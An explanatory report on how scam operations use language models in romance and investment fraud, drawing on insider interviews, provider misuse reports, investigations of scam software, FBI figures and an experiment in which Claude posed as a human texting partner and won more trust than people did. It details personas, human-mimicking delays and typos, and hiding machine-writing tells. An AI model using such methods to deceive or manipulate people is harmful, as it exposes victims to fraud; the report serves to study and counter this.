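# Large language models in romance fraud and what model providers can do to detect it

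## What is romance fraud, and where does a language model fit in?

Romance fraud is the crime of deceiving someone into a fake romantic or close relationship to take their money. The fraudster uses a persona, an invented person with a name, photographs, a job and a past. The person the fraudster pursues is the target, who becomes a victim after losing money. Contact usually starts on a dating app, on social media or with an unexpected text message, and the two may never meet. Fraud centres in Southeast Asia use romance as one of several methods, and take an estimated $10 billion a year from Americans alone, according to Marketplace's *Inside a Cambodian cyber scam compound* (2026).

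Most of the work in romance fraud is writing messages. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write them in many languages and in the voice of any character the user describes. Whether it can take over the fraudster's work depends on what that work consists of, who does it now and how they would get access to a model.

### Two forms and a disputed name

In classic romance fraud, the scammer claims to need money, perhaps for a hospital bill or a plane ticket so the couple can meet, and tends to ask early. Oak and Shafiq (2025), in *Hello, is this Anna?*, contrast this with romance baiting, in which the scammer seems to have plenty of money and recommends a fake investment. Victims of romance baiting believe the money is still theirs and growing in a trading account, whereas victims of the classic scam know they are giving or lending it to someone else.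 Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025), in *Victim as a Service*, point out that some scammers never ask for money and instead lead the target to ask whether they can invest too, so a conversation can run for weeks without the request that most people would take as the warning sign.

The Chinese term for romance baiting is *sha zhu pan*, which became "pig butchering" in English. Fraudsters coined the term, likening the target to a pig they fatten with affection before slaughter. *Are fraud victims nothing more than animals?* (Whittaker, Lazarus and Corcoran, 2024) objects to the name, drawing on the psychologist Albert Bandura's work on how people excuse the harm they do. It argues that the term helps offenders, because it is easier to rob someone after denying them human qualities, and that officials and reporters who repeat it injure the victim a second time. INTERPOL (2024), the international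 police organisation, called for "romance baiting" instead, arguing that the old name shames victims and keeps them from coming forward.

Boing Boing's *Interpol's bizarre attempt to rebrand major online fraud scheme* (2024) ridiculed the idea that vocabulary, rather than embarrassment, keeps victims quiet. Of the 26 victims whom Oak and Shafiq interviewed, 69% found "pig butchering" offensive, and some gave the name as one reason for not reporting the crime. This is fair evidence that the term offends victims but weaker evidence that it discourages reporting, because the study had no comparison group of victims who had only heard a gentler term. Oak and Shafiq kept "pig butchering" in their own paper because more people recognised it. "Romance baiting" doesn't describe every case either, since only 16 of the 26 victims believed they were in a romance. The others thought they had found a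 business partner or a mentor.

### From first message to loss

*Love, Lies, and Language Models*, by Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, divides romance baiting into three stages: Hook, Line and Sinker. The following case of Martin is invented, but its steps and the amounts of money match what victims and scam workers have described.

In the Hook stage, scammers make contact and filter their targets. Martin, a widowed engineer of 58, gets a text asking whether the vet can still see Biscuit on Thursday. He replies that it is the wrong number. The sender apologises, thanks him for answering so kindly and introduces herself as Elena, who imports furniture. Within three days Elena knows his age, his job, his town, what time he goes to bed and that he has savings. Her questions follow a list. A Malaysian survivor of a compound in Myanmar told Gressel and colleagues that workers had to collect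 such facts in the first few conversations, and the team then decided whether to carry on. Workers drop people who have little money, answer rarely or keep voicing doubts, because the next stage takes weeks of labour. Martin passes, and Elena suggests moving to an encrypted messaging app. When a scam begins on a dating site or a social network, this move also means that the platform's fraud checks no longer cover the conversation.

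The Line is the trust-building stage. For three months Elena writes every morning and asks at midday whether Martin has eaten. She remembers his daughter's exam and agrees with him on nearly everything. They have one short video call, which an organised operation can fake with a stand-in or face-swapping software. Now and then she mentions that her uncle trades cryptocurrency and has taught her a little.

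The pace varies widely. Oak and Shafiq's interviewees described between 3 and 11 months of bonding before investment came up. Spokoyny and colleagues recorded a much quicker scammer with Chatterbox, a system in which a language model poses as a victim and keeps real scammers talking. That scammer asked to change apps after five days, brought up bitcoin within ten and pressed the supposed victim to install a trading app on day 12.

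In the Sinker stage, the scammer takes the money. Martin asks how the trading works, and Elena helps him open an account on a trading site. He puts in $100. Within a week the site shows $240, and when he withdraws $60 the money really arrives. He adds $5,000, then $30,000 of savings, then $15,000 from a loan, while Elena tells him about an opportunity that closes on Friday. When he tries to withdraw the balance, now shown as $160,000, the site requires him to pay 30% of it, $48,000, in tax first. Martin refuses, and Elena stops answering. He has lost just over $50,000.

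No trading takes place. The scammers control the site and choose the balance it displays. One Chinese survivor told Gressel and colleagues that a replica platform, including source code, cost a little over $200 on a shopping website. It is unclear how often scammers allow the early payout. Gressel and colleagues describe it as frequent, but only three of Oak and Shafiq's 26 interviewees reported receiving one. Sixteen were asked to pay fees or taxes, and four did. Fifteen of the 26 later lost money to people posing as police or other officials.

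### Who does the work

A scam compound is a guarded site where many workers, some of them trafficked, run online scams. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office, cites estimates of at least 300,000 people in the scam workforce, from 66 countries, and places 74% of compounds in the Mekong region. Survivors described walled sites with armed guards, supermarkets, restaurants and casinos. At an abandoned compound in Cambodia, Marketplace's reporter found call scripts and a handwritten note on how to connect romantically with a victim. The note advised imagining a shared life with a yard, a cat and a daughter. The government counted 11,000 mobile phones at the site.

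The operation is organised like a call centre. *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia's multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (Mishra, 2026) describes separate units for finding targets, writing scripts and moving money. Gressel and colleagues found that a compound may house several "companies", each with its own divisions, personnel department and training. New workers receive a playbook that tells them how to keep up a persona and answer objections, so they need little social skill. When a target trusts the persona enough, the worker must hand the conversation over to senior staff, who run the Sinker while the target still sees Elena's name on the screen.

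Gressel and colleagues worked out how roughly 300 staff in one Myanmar division were split across roles, using insiders' accounts, floor plans sketched by trafficking victims and staffing data confirmed by personnel officers. About 87% of the staff, or some 260 people, did Hook and Line work. The remaining 13% covered the Sinker, management, money laundering and technical systems. The paper's abstract gives 87% as the share of scam labour in general, but a count of one division can't support that claim. Interviews with 145 insiders from many sites do support the broader pattern, in which junior workers chat with victims and senior workers collect the money.

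Compounds set quotas for their workers and enforce them with violence. OHCHR interviewed 19 survivors, who described confiscated passports and working days of 16 to 19 hours. A Thai survivor had to bring in $9,500 a day to avoid fines, beatings or sale to another compound. A Bangladeshi survivor had to sign an 18-month contract that committed him to $200,000 in profit. OHCHR chose these interviewees because they were trafficking victims, so their accounts show how compounds treat trafficked workers but can't be used to estimate how many workers came willingly.

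The latest reporting differs on whether scam workers are trafficked or apply voluntarily. The Straits Times' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026) reports a July warning by the UN migration agency. Le (2026), in *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread*, reports that voluntary applicants increasingly fill the jobs advertised on Telegram channels. Both may be right, because a job advertisement does not show what happens to applicants on arrival. OHCHR notes that even people who expected shady online work did not expect to be locked in.

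Some scam operations are moving out of large compounds. Cambodia's government announced in August 2026 that no compounds remained in the country. Two months earlier, Reuters' *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns* (2026) had reported dozens of suspected sites still operating. Le found operators regrouping in hotels and apartments, in Cambodia and abroad. A Vietnamese investigator told Le that a 15-person operation in Vietnam would cost less than $4,000 to start, since Telegram sellers now offer scripts, stolen data and money laundering as services. Large compounds were never the only setting, and *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026) also counts prisons, villas and small offices among the world's scam centres.

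### What a language model is and how people reach one

A language model is a program that calculates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. It adds that piece and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, including novels, arguments and letters of consolation, and is then trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. It does not need feelings to write a tender message, because tender writing has patterns, as any other style does.

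Developers steer a model with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions they give it before any conversation starts. A shop might instruct the model to answer questions about deliveries politely, and a game studio might instruct it to play a medieval innkeeper. A fraudster sets up a persona for romance fraud in the same way.

A model provider is the company that runs a model and sells or gives access to it. The simplest way to use a model is through a consumer chat account, where a person types or pastes text into a website or app and copies out the answer by hand. Businesses more often use an API, which lets their software send text to the provider's model and receive replies. Their program can then handle thousands of conversations without anyone typing. Many people use a model without dealing with its provider, through a translation tool or companion app whose maker pays for the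 API. Resellers also sell access to a provider's model, often hiding who the real user is. Anyone with suitable hardware can also download an open-weight model and run it without its maker seeing how it is used.

These routes matter because a provider's defences work only on what passes through its own systems. The main defence is usage monitoring, the automatic and human checks on how people use the models. It relies on classifiers, which are programs that sort text or accounts into categories such as "suspicious" and "not suspicious". A false positive occurs when a classifier flags a real couple's messages as a scam. Some business customers have a zero data retention arrangement, which means the provider does not store their prompts and replies and so has less to check afterwards. Providers can also ban accounts or train a model to refuse certain work. Two other measures are aimed at the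 person receiving the messages. AI disclosure means that the model tells the person it is a machine, and a watermark is a statistical pattern in generated text that a detector can later recognise.

### Why a scam made of messages suits such a tool

Martin's conversation with Elena is almost entirely text, and much of Elena's side comes from a playbook. Another survivor from Myanmar told Gressel and colleagues that workers "just had to copy and paste" from their scripts. A language model given the earlier messages can go beyond the script and bring up the daughter's exam, and it can write to Martin in English and to someone else in Portuguese. It also doesn't need a dormitory, which police could raid. Because chat workers hand over to senior staff, an operation could replace some of the chat workers with software without changing the senior staff's work or the money laundering. Scam workers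 already use chatbots for parts of the job.

A language model alone can't do everything romance fraud requires. An ordinary chatbot waits for someone to write first, replies immediately in long, tidy paragraphs, and doesn't track the time between messages. Scammers have to build additional software to make it text like a busy person, and they need other tools for video calls. The insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed also considered the Sinker stage too valuable to trust to a machine, because one clumsy reply at that point can waste months of preparation.

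The Line is the awkward part for a model provider because people in love send each other the same kinds of messages. In the three months before Martin opens his trading account, Elena asks how he slept, sympathises about his knee and wishes him luck at work. Some people in love already ask a chatbot for help wording messages like these.

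## How do scam operations use language models?

Scam workers ask chatbots for much the same help with wording as people in love do, and they also need a great deal of translation. They usually copy text by hand between the conversation with the target and a ChatGPT window. Former workers and managers can describe a whole shift of this, but only in the compounds they knew. Model providers have the text that scammers typed into their accounts, but they rarely learn what the target received or paid. Investigators have also analyzed software sold to scam operations, which shows what a worker could do with it but not how often anyone did.

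### A shift with ChatGPT

In late 2024, Gressel and colleagues added questions about AI to their interviews with insiders. All 34 who answered said they used ChatGPT daily, and 30 said they also used a VPN, which hides a user's location by routing internet traffic through another place. Workers started this routine after several weeks of training.

In the invented case of Martin, the worker who plays Elena might read only Chinese. When Martin writes that his knee kept him awake, the worker pastes his message into ChatGPT and asks for a Chinese translation. The worker then types a short answer, asks ChatGPT to put it into warm, natural English, and copies the result into the chat. A worker who can't think of an answer can paste in the conversation so far and ask for a suitable reply.

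Gressel and colleagues found that workers routinely used language models in three ways. They polished drafts to fit a persona, such as an "upper-class professional", translated messages into languages including Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian, and had ChatGPT draft replies from pasted chat history. "It is all ChatGPT now," said one worker, who spoke no English and preferred it to Google Translate because it could write in different emotional tones. This helps in romance fraud because "have you eaten?" can sound tender or impersonal depending on the translation.

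Other uses were still at the pilot stage. Some operations had a model write many variations of the opening "wrong number" text. Managers at some companies collected instructions that had worked well and gave them to staff. In small tests, one worker used a model to answer several targets at once. An insider described bots that sent the first greeting, with a person taking over once the target replied. No interviewee reported a language model that ran the whole trust-building stage or a complete scam. Insiders said this was mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than an API. That comparison dates from 2024 and 2025, and Gressel and colleagues expected falling prices to change it.

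All 34 people Gressel and colleagues interviewed said their operations used ChatGPT, so the practice is common across the compounds the researchers' networks reach. The interviews can't be used to estimate a percentage for the industry, because the researchers recruited through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, and people from the same network may have worked in the same places. The same result from a random sample of the whole scam workforce would have given 95% confidence that at least nine in ten workers were in operations that used ChatGPT. The interviews also provide little information about small teams in apartments. The number of interviewees who drafted replies with language tools, as opposed to translating them, is unknown, because Gressel and colleagues call a practice "routine" if at least 75% of the 34 reported it but apply that label to language tools as a group.

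Journalists have collected more detailed accounts from fewer people. Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) describes Duncan Okindo, a 26-year-old Kenyan who accepted a customer service job in Bangkok and ended up in KK Park, a compound on Myanmar's border with Thailand. He spent four months there in a room with hundreds of other forced workers, many of whom used the free version of ChatGPT. Okindo targeted American real-estate agents, posing as a wealthy investor. This was investment fraud rather than romance fraud, but the work was similar. His bosses supplied a day-by-day script for when to talk about property and when to bring up cryptocurrency.

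Okindo used ChatGPT to answer questions his script didn't cover. He posed as a cattle rancher from Texas or a soybean producer from Alabama, and the real estate agents he targeted sometimes asked about cryptocurrency or house prices in a particular American town. He copied their questions into the chatbot and sent back credible answers. He also used it to find local expressions. "If you miss any point, the realtor will know that you are a scam," he told Reuters. He had to keep at least ten conversations going and persuade two agents a day to deposit money, and workers who missed their quotas faced beatings and shocks from electric batons.

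Reuters could not verify every detail of this account. HAART Kenya, an anti-trafficking group that helped rescue Okindo, confirmed that he was among several Kenyans freed from compounds in 2025, and his story broadly matched what about a dozen other forced workers had told Reuters. Reuters also interviewed a Burmese man who had been forced to work on romance scams in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. He said ChatGPT let him court dozens of targets at once with poems and flirtatious messages, and that the writing made victims "trust more in us". A scammer can more easily tell that his work has become faster than whether the writing is why victims trusted him. Gressel and colleagues examined the question of trust in a week-long experiment.

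### What providers found in scammers' accounts

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published several cases from accounts it banned. The company can read what the scammers entered, so these cases don't depend on anyone's memory. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes accounts that appeared to operate from Cambodia and whose users worked mainly in Chinese. They used ChatGPT to write public comments, which they posted on Facebook, X and Instagram from profiles with pictures of young women. Most were replies to men over 40, often in the medical professions, and many were about golf. Some of the posts they answered were months or years old.

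More often, users had the model translate private chats from Chinese into Japanese or English and back. Occasionally a user asked for a reply in the voice of a character, such as a flirty young woman, and supplied her name, education, job and hobbies. The biography usually included dabbling in online investment. The conversations then followed much the same course as Martin's, including the profits made on a relative's advice.

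Many of these attempts failed. Some targets called the conversation a scam or told the sender to leave them alone, and some public comments got no response. Interviews with victims can't reveal these failures, since people who saw through the scam early never became victims. OpenAI could not see any payments, but it found references to individual transactions worth thousands of dollars and inferred that at least some targets had paid.

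Translation was also the main use in a wider set of cases later that year, described in OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025). The networks probably worked from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Most of their exchanges with ChatGPT were for simple tasks, and most of the scams followed playbooks that predate the technology. A few operations were more ambitious. One Cambodian network generated detailed lives for fake investment experts, then pasted in messages from targets and had ChatGPT answer in character. Another invited people to a WhatsApp group where half a dozen members appeared to be discussing their investments. The scammers had written the whole discussion in Chinese and translated it in one block. Some scammers in Cambodia also told the model to leave out em-dashes, which many readers now see as a sign of machine writing.

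Most of these networks sold fake investments without courting anyone first, but they are still relevant to romance fraud because one operation may run both kinds of scam. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) described a network in or near Poipet, a Cambodian town on the Thai border. Its members posed as lovers who later recommended cryptocurrency or gold trading, as gambling companies with bonuses to pay out, and as police officers collecting fines. They used ChatGPT to translate and write their messages and to produce images of false passports, legal notices and trading screens.

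Scammers may use language models to target victims again after the romance has ended. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group, probably also in Cambodia, that posed as lawyers who recover money for scam victims. The group mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages, sometimes asking for American English or a lawyer's style. It also used ChatGPT to generate a fake New York State Bar Association membership card and confidentiality agreements meant to discourage victims from asking anyone else for help.

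All of this evidence comes from operations that OpenAI noticed and chose to publish. It can't show what undetected scammers do, and a provider may notice requests for forged documents more easily than requests to translate small talk. *Scam operations* estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them, but OpenAI can count only the scam use it recognises, so the true ratio may be lower. The locations are also OpenAI's own judgements, which it describes as "likely" or "very likely".

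### A chatbot that greets the target

The published case closest to an automated romance scam is the one OpenAI named "Date Bait". It targeted young men in Indonesia. Its operators, very probably based in Cambodia, used both ordinary ChatGPT accounts and an API connection, a combination of manual and automated work that OpenAI called unusual.

The scam began with paid social media ads for a dating and escort service called Klub Romantis. The scammers aimed the ads at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. Anyone who followed the link reached a chatbot instructed to act as a flirtatious receptionist. It offered a menu of types of women and relationships, then sent the man to Telegram with a promotional code that let the scammers track him.

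On Telegram, the operation used both automated replies and people working with ChatGPT. The receptionist's messages became more romantic and more sexually explicit, and she invited the man to join a dating platform. There he saw profiles of "available girls" and a stream of machine-written announcements congratulating invented customers on their prizes. A "mentor" then took over the conversation, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages that urged the man to complete a series of tasks, such as buying a VIP card, supporting his chosen woman in a competition or paying a hotel deposit. Each task cost more than the last. Finally, the scammers demanded an invented fee, designed to extract the largest payment he could make. They called this the "kill", and they blocked him once he had paid.

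Date Bait is easier to automate than romance baiting. The man came to the scammers through an advertisement and expected a commercial service, so nobody had to explain a chance meeting or keep up a friendship for three months. A receptionist who offers a menu can also work from a short set of instructions. The case shows software making first contact and carrying on part of the conversation, which is more than the greeting bots in the insider interviews did. But it doesn't show that a chatbot could have played Elena, because romance baiting demands more than Date Bait does.

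The size of the operation is uncertain. OpenAI wrote that the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month, but added that its main evidence was the scammers' own inputs, which it could not verify. Those inputs suggested that the scammers were in contact with hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day. Some of the figures came from internal status reports, which workers may exaggerate under pressure to meet quotas. OpenAI also thought that the targeted advertisements did much to attract the men, so the result can't be credited to the chatbot alone.

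### Software sold to scam operations

Several businesses have sold ways to avoid copying text between windows, which is slow. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Telegram bot that its operators marketed for romance scams. Users could choose among several companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, which the menu labelled the "high EQ model", meaning the one with the most emotional intelligence. Other models supplied profile images. One screenshot shows a user asking for a compliment to send to a potential victim. The bot supported several languages for targets in the United States, Japan and Korea, but its own messages were mostly in Chinese.

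More than 10,000 people used this bot each month, which shows a sizeable market for such a service. The figure includes all users, whatever their purpose and whichever model they used. Anthropic did not report how many of them were defrauding someone or how many requests reached Claude. Scammers have also used Claude in a network of fake dating apps, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

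More elaborate products build the model into the worker's chat program. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates security threats, learned of three such products by interviewing scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines, and examines them in *Deceptive by Design* (2026). Two, SCRM Champion and CloudSeven, belonged to a suite of 13 products called 007TG. The sellers presented all three as software for Chinese companies expanding abroad.

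| Tool | Main purpose | Models and services C4ADS found | How C4ADS identified them |
|---|---|---|---|
| KT Smart Translation | Translates chats on 14 platforms and helps the worker stay in character | ChatGPT, Google Translate, DeepL and Papago for translation; chatbots running on GPT-4 and Gemini | Product pages and code from the downloaded program; GPT-4 by asking the chatbot |
| SCRM Champion | Manages conversations on 15 platforms and writes replies | OpenAI models, and possibly others through a service called Dify | The product's own list of connections; its code was encrypted |
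| CloudSeven | Monitors workers' computers and reports on their performance | More than 20 models and providers, including Claude, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen | Code from the downloaded program |

KT Smart Translation lets a worker log in to WhatsApp, Facebook or another platform from within the program. It translates Martin's messages into the worker's language and the worker's replies into English, and it supports more than 100 languages. A role-play chatbot beside the conversation can store facts that the worker gives it about a profession. If Elena imports furniture and Martin asks about customs duties, the worker can get an answer that fits her job. A second chatbot searches the web. Okindo did both tasks by copying questions into ChatGPT, but a worker using KT doesn't have to leave the conversation.

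SCRM Champion resembles the software sales departments use to track customers. ("SCRM" probably stands for "social customer relationship management".) It gathers a worker's accounts on one screen, where an assistant can write automatic replies or suggest the next message. Its connection to Dify, a platform for building programs on top of language models, lets its makers switch between models and combine several requests in one. In 2024 someone apparently acting for 007TG advertised for a freelance engineer to build the product. The advertiser wanted a system that would show whether a colleague had already spoken to the same person and let workers share their leads. An operation that hands Martin from a chat worker to a senior colleague needs that kind of record. These are only the features the buyer ordered, however, and C4ADS could not inspect the finished code.

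The evidence for some of these model identifications is stronger than for others. C4ADS concluded that KT's role-play chatbot runs on GPT-4 after opening a trial version and asking it. That is weak evidence, because a model can be wrong about its own version and its system prompt can dictate the answer. SCRM Champion's own documentation is better evidence that it connects to OpenAI. The long list of models in CloudSeven's code shows which ones the program can call, but a customer may have used only one. C4ADS could not determine which models, if any, power the monitoring.

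The features alone do not prove that the makers built these programs for crime. The Associated Press (AP), which carried out the analysis with C4ADS, noted that the software also has legitimate uses. An exporter with customers in ten countries, for example, also wants translation and a shared contact list. C4ADS based its suspicion on the wider pattern. KT's websites displayed testimonials from apparently invented customers, its claimed company did not appear in Singapore's register, and 007TG's other products helped users conceal their identity and avoid bans. 007TG closed in December 2025, saying that hackers had disabled its systems, so anyone checking these findings must now rely partly on archived pages.

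AP's *US tech powers global scam industry*, published in June 2026 with the documentary series FRONTLINE, describes the work of Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar. He posed as Ella, a 28-year-old from Singapore, and had four days to make each target fall in love. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people through dozens of profiles, using software with American language models built in. The records he smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in one month, in at least 17 countries.

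Over 30 working days of 16 hours each, 50,000 targets comes to one every 35 seconds. Most of them can have received little more than an opening message, so the number measures how many people one worker could approach, not how many he courted. The spread of countries is more revealing because nobody speaks all the targets' languages, so the records are good evidence of large-scale machine translation. They are weaker evidence of language model use, because programs such as KT also offer conventional translation services.

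AP says its investigation drew on tens of thousands of leaked files, videos and photographs, and on interviews with 58 victims and about three dozen current and former scammers. It also included data on more than 200,000 internet connections from four compounds in Myanmar, which identifies the companies that carried the traffic but contains no information about AI. TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, calculated for AP that scammers who bought the two sets of tools took in tens of millions of dollars. The total doesn't show how much they would have earned without the software. AP found no evidence that the American technology companies had done anything illegal, but it questioned how vigorously they enforce their own rules against fraud. OpenAI banned three accounts based on information AP shared.

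### Running the office

Scam operations also use language models for administrative work. The centre in Myanmar that OpenAI reported in October 2025 used ChatGPT to organise schedules, draft announcements, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage accounts. Some of its operators also asked it what penalties people face for running online scams. In Date Bait, ChatGPT translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. It also produced daily reports that listed each target, the staff assigned to him and the amount the scammers hoped to take in the final "kill".

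The network in Poipet kept records of its workers' debts, salary deductions, fines and loan repayments. Its members used ChatGPT to create job advertisements for "chatters" that promised flights, meals and work permits, and some of their conversations referred to detention and attempts to escape. OpenAI could not establish what had happened to any particular person, but the records are consistent with the debts and fines that survivors of other compounds have described. The records also come from managers, who seldom give interviews.

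Software makers serve these managers too. CloudSeven takes random screenshots of workers' computers, logs their hours and generates reports on their behaviour. SCRM Champion advertised an analysis of how a target's mood changes over a conversation, which C4ADS thought could help supervisors judge whether a worker was making progress. KT can translate a recorded chat into Chinese at any time, so a supervisor who speaks only Chinese can check what a Kenyan worker has written to an American in English. This lets the operation recruit people whatever languages they speak. It also makes it harder for a trafficked worker to warn a target without the boss finding out.

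### Where the accounts agree and where they conflict

Insiders, providers and investigators all say that scam operations use language models to translate messages and draft replies. Their agreement is good evidence because the sources have different weaknesses. Former workers may misremember, but Gressel and colleagues could study them without a provider having caught them first. OpenAI's records cover only the accounts it caught, but they contain what scammers typed at the time. C4ADS and AP should count as one source on the software because they investigated it together.

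The accounts differ more on how much of the conversation a machine conducts. Gressel and colleagues described using a model to answer several targets at once as a pilot, whereas the Burmese man who spoke to Reuters said courting dozens at a time was his ordinary work. Part of the difference may be one of definition, since a worker can keep dozens of conversations open and still send each reply by hand. The dates also matter, because the insider interviews ended in 2025, while OpenAI published Date Bait in February 2026 and AP published Koorimannil's account that June. Even these later cases involve human workers, and none documents a romance that software conducted from the first message to the victim's financial loss.

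The evidence conflicts more sharply on Chinese models. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that they had strict instructions to avoid them because their bosses feared surveillance by the Chinese government. Yet CloudSeven's code includes connections to DeepSeek, Qwen, Doubao and several other Chinese models, and the advertisement for SCRM Champion called for the Chinese translation services iFlytek and Youdao. The makers may have wanted to offer every popular model to a broad range of customers, in which case the list is weak evidence of what compounds chose. The rule may also vary between operations, since C4ADS traced the 007TG tools to scammers in the Philippines, while many of the insiders Gressel and colleagues quote had worked in Myanmar or Cambodia.

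A compound could also avoid the surveillance risk and still use Chinese models by running open-weight versions of DeepSeek or Qwen itself. Neither Gressel and colleagues nor C4ADS documents a compound that does this.

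## How much difference do language models make to the fraud?

A scam worker can use ChatGPT every day without taking any more money than before. To measure the difference it makes, researchers would have to compare similar scams run with and without a language model, which they can't arrange with real criminals. Police statistics include only the fraud that victims noticed and chose to report. Experiments can compare a model with a person, but they have to replace the theft with something harmless.

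### What American victims reported

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports of online crime from the public. In 2025 it began marking complaints that mention AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 such complaints, with losses of about $893 million. It is the centre's first annual report with a section on AI, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026).

| Type of crime | All complaints | AI-related complaints | All losses | AI-related losses |
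|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,008,597 | 22,364 (2.2%) | $20.877 billion | $893 million (4.3%) |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 (6.0%) | $8.649 billion | $632 million (7.3%) |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | 626 (2.7%) | $929 million | $19 million (2.0%) |

In the FBI's figures, AI played a part in only a fiftieth of romance losses, but the FBI probably counts many cases of romance baiting as investment fraud. It gives each complaint a single crime type, though a case like Martin's romance with Elena, which ended on a fake trading site, would fit both romance and investment fraud. Its description of cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost victims $7.2 billion, includes first contact through dating apps and text messages.

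The romance row also includes cases unrelated to courtship, such as the "grandparent" scam, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, sometimes with a cloned voice. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to such distress scams. The FBI gives that figure in its paragraph on AI and romance. If it is part of the $19 million, about $14 million remains for everything else in the category.

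A bigger problem is that the FBI counts a complaint as AI-related when it contains a reference to AI, so in most cases the victim must have noticed or suspected its use. A victim may mention AI after a video call in which the lips don't match the words, but a well-translated text message gives them no reason to. If the worker playing Elena uses ChatGPT successfully, Martin reads friendly, natural English and has nothing unusual to report.

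The 626 romance complaints that mention AI could therefore reflect very different levels of language model use. If scammers used a model in one in ten of the 23,159 romance cases, 27% of those victims would have to mention AI to produce that count. If scammers used one in half of the cases, only about 5% would have to.

The definition can also count scams that didn't use AI. A victim may blame AI wrongly, and a complaint about a fake trading program advertised as "AI-powered" would qualify even if a person had typed every message. SecureWorld calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is probably right for losses to scams that used AI, since many scam workers use chatbots without their targets knowing, but not for losses that AI caused, because many of these victims might have lost the same money to a scammer without it. The total also includes scams that used cloned voices and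 fake celebrity videos, which the FBI does not separate from text.

The FBI compares the $632 million with more than $8 billion in total investment losses and concludes from the gap that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. Interviews with scam workers make this likely, but the gap isn't enough to show it, because scams without any AI would produce the same gap. The report also warns that scammers use chat generators to make their scripts more believable and to produce thousands of conversations that look different to each target, but it gives no figures for either practice.

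If language models made scams much more lucrative, AI-related complaints might show larger losses. Losses are larger in AI-related investment fraud complaints, at about $145,000 per complaint compared with $118,500 for all investment fraud complaints. But they are smaller in AI-related confidence and romance fraud complaints, at about $30,000 compared with $40,000 for all complaints of that type. Neither comparison isolates the effect of AI, because people who recognise AI may differ from other victims. For example, someone who has lost a large sum has more reason to find out how the scam worked.

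Changes over time don't show how much difference language models make either, because the FBI has no count of AI-related cases for earlier years. Romance losses among people aged 60 and over rose by half, from $389 million in 2024 to $584 million in 2025. But this age group's romance complaints rose by 34%, slightly less than the 37% increase in its complaints about all crimes. The average loss per romance complaint rose by about 12%, to $57,000. Better-written messages may have contributed to that increase, but so may a few very large cases or richer victims.

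### A week of texting with a person and a model

Gressel and colleagues ran an experiment on the Line, the trust-building stage. They recruited 36 volunteers from the first author's university community and connected networks. Four took part in a pilot and 32 enrolled in the main study. Ten of the 32 withdrew, which the researchers attributed to lack of time or interest, leaving 22 people from 12 countries.

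The participants thought they were helping with research into how people form relationships online. For seven days, each of them texted two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day each, without calls, video or voice notes. They didn't know that one of the partners was a language model. Both partners, the person and the model, followed a seven-day plan drawn from scam playbooks and victims' chats, but each had a separate persona and topics. The conversations stayed platonic for ethical reasons.

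The researchers had to build a program around the model to make it text like a person with a job. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the messages, and OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised each day's chat. Every morning the program gave Claude its persona, the plan for the day, the summaries so far and the 20 most recent messages. One persona was a 31-year-old freelance software engineer from Mumbai. Replies were meant to be 10 to 30 words long. The program split them into bursts, added small typing errors and delayed them, sometimes by minutes. It also took the persona offline at night. After a long silence, a model judged whether the participant seemed open to more conversation, and if so, the program sent a light message to restart it.

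On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app that stood in for the fake trading app in a real scam. The participants then rated both partners on three standard questionnaires. One of these gives separate scores for reliableness and emotional trust, and the researchers averaged the results into an overall score.

| Measure | Questionnaire | p-value |
|---|---|---|
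| Emotional trust | Specific Interpersonal Trust Scale | 0.004 |
| Reliableness | Specific Interpersonal Trust Scale | 0.076 |
| Trust in online communication | Virtual Environment Interpersonal Trust Scale | 0.085 |
| Felt connection | Connection During Conversations Scale | 0.020 |
| Overall trust | Average of the scales | 0.007 |

The model scored higher than the human partners on every measure. Its average overall score was 3.78 out of 5, about half a point above the human partners' 3.31 (Greenberg, 2026, *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, WIRED). The p-value for the overall result was 0.007, which means that if the two partners were in truth equally trusted, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 0.7% of the time. Researchers usually accept any p-value below 0.05, but a limit of 0.01 is safer with five tests on the same people. The results for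 emotional trust and overall trust meet that stricter limit.

Participants also complied more often with the model's request to install an app (about 46%, or roughly 10 people) than with the human partners' request (18%, or roughly 4 people).

Participants also wrote far more to the model than to their human partners. Gressel and colleagues report that the model received 70% to 80% of all the messages participants sent, and describe this as nearly twice as many as the human partners received. Those percentages would mean 2.3 to 4 times as many. One participant called the model's company "almost addictive", and others praised it as a good listener.

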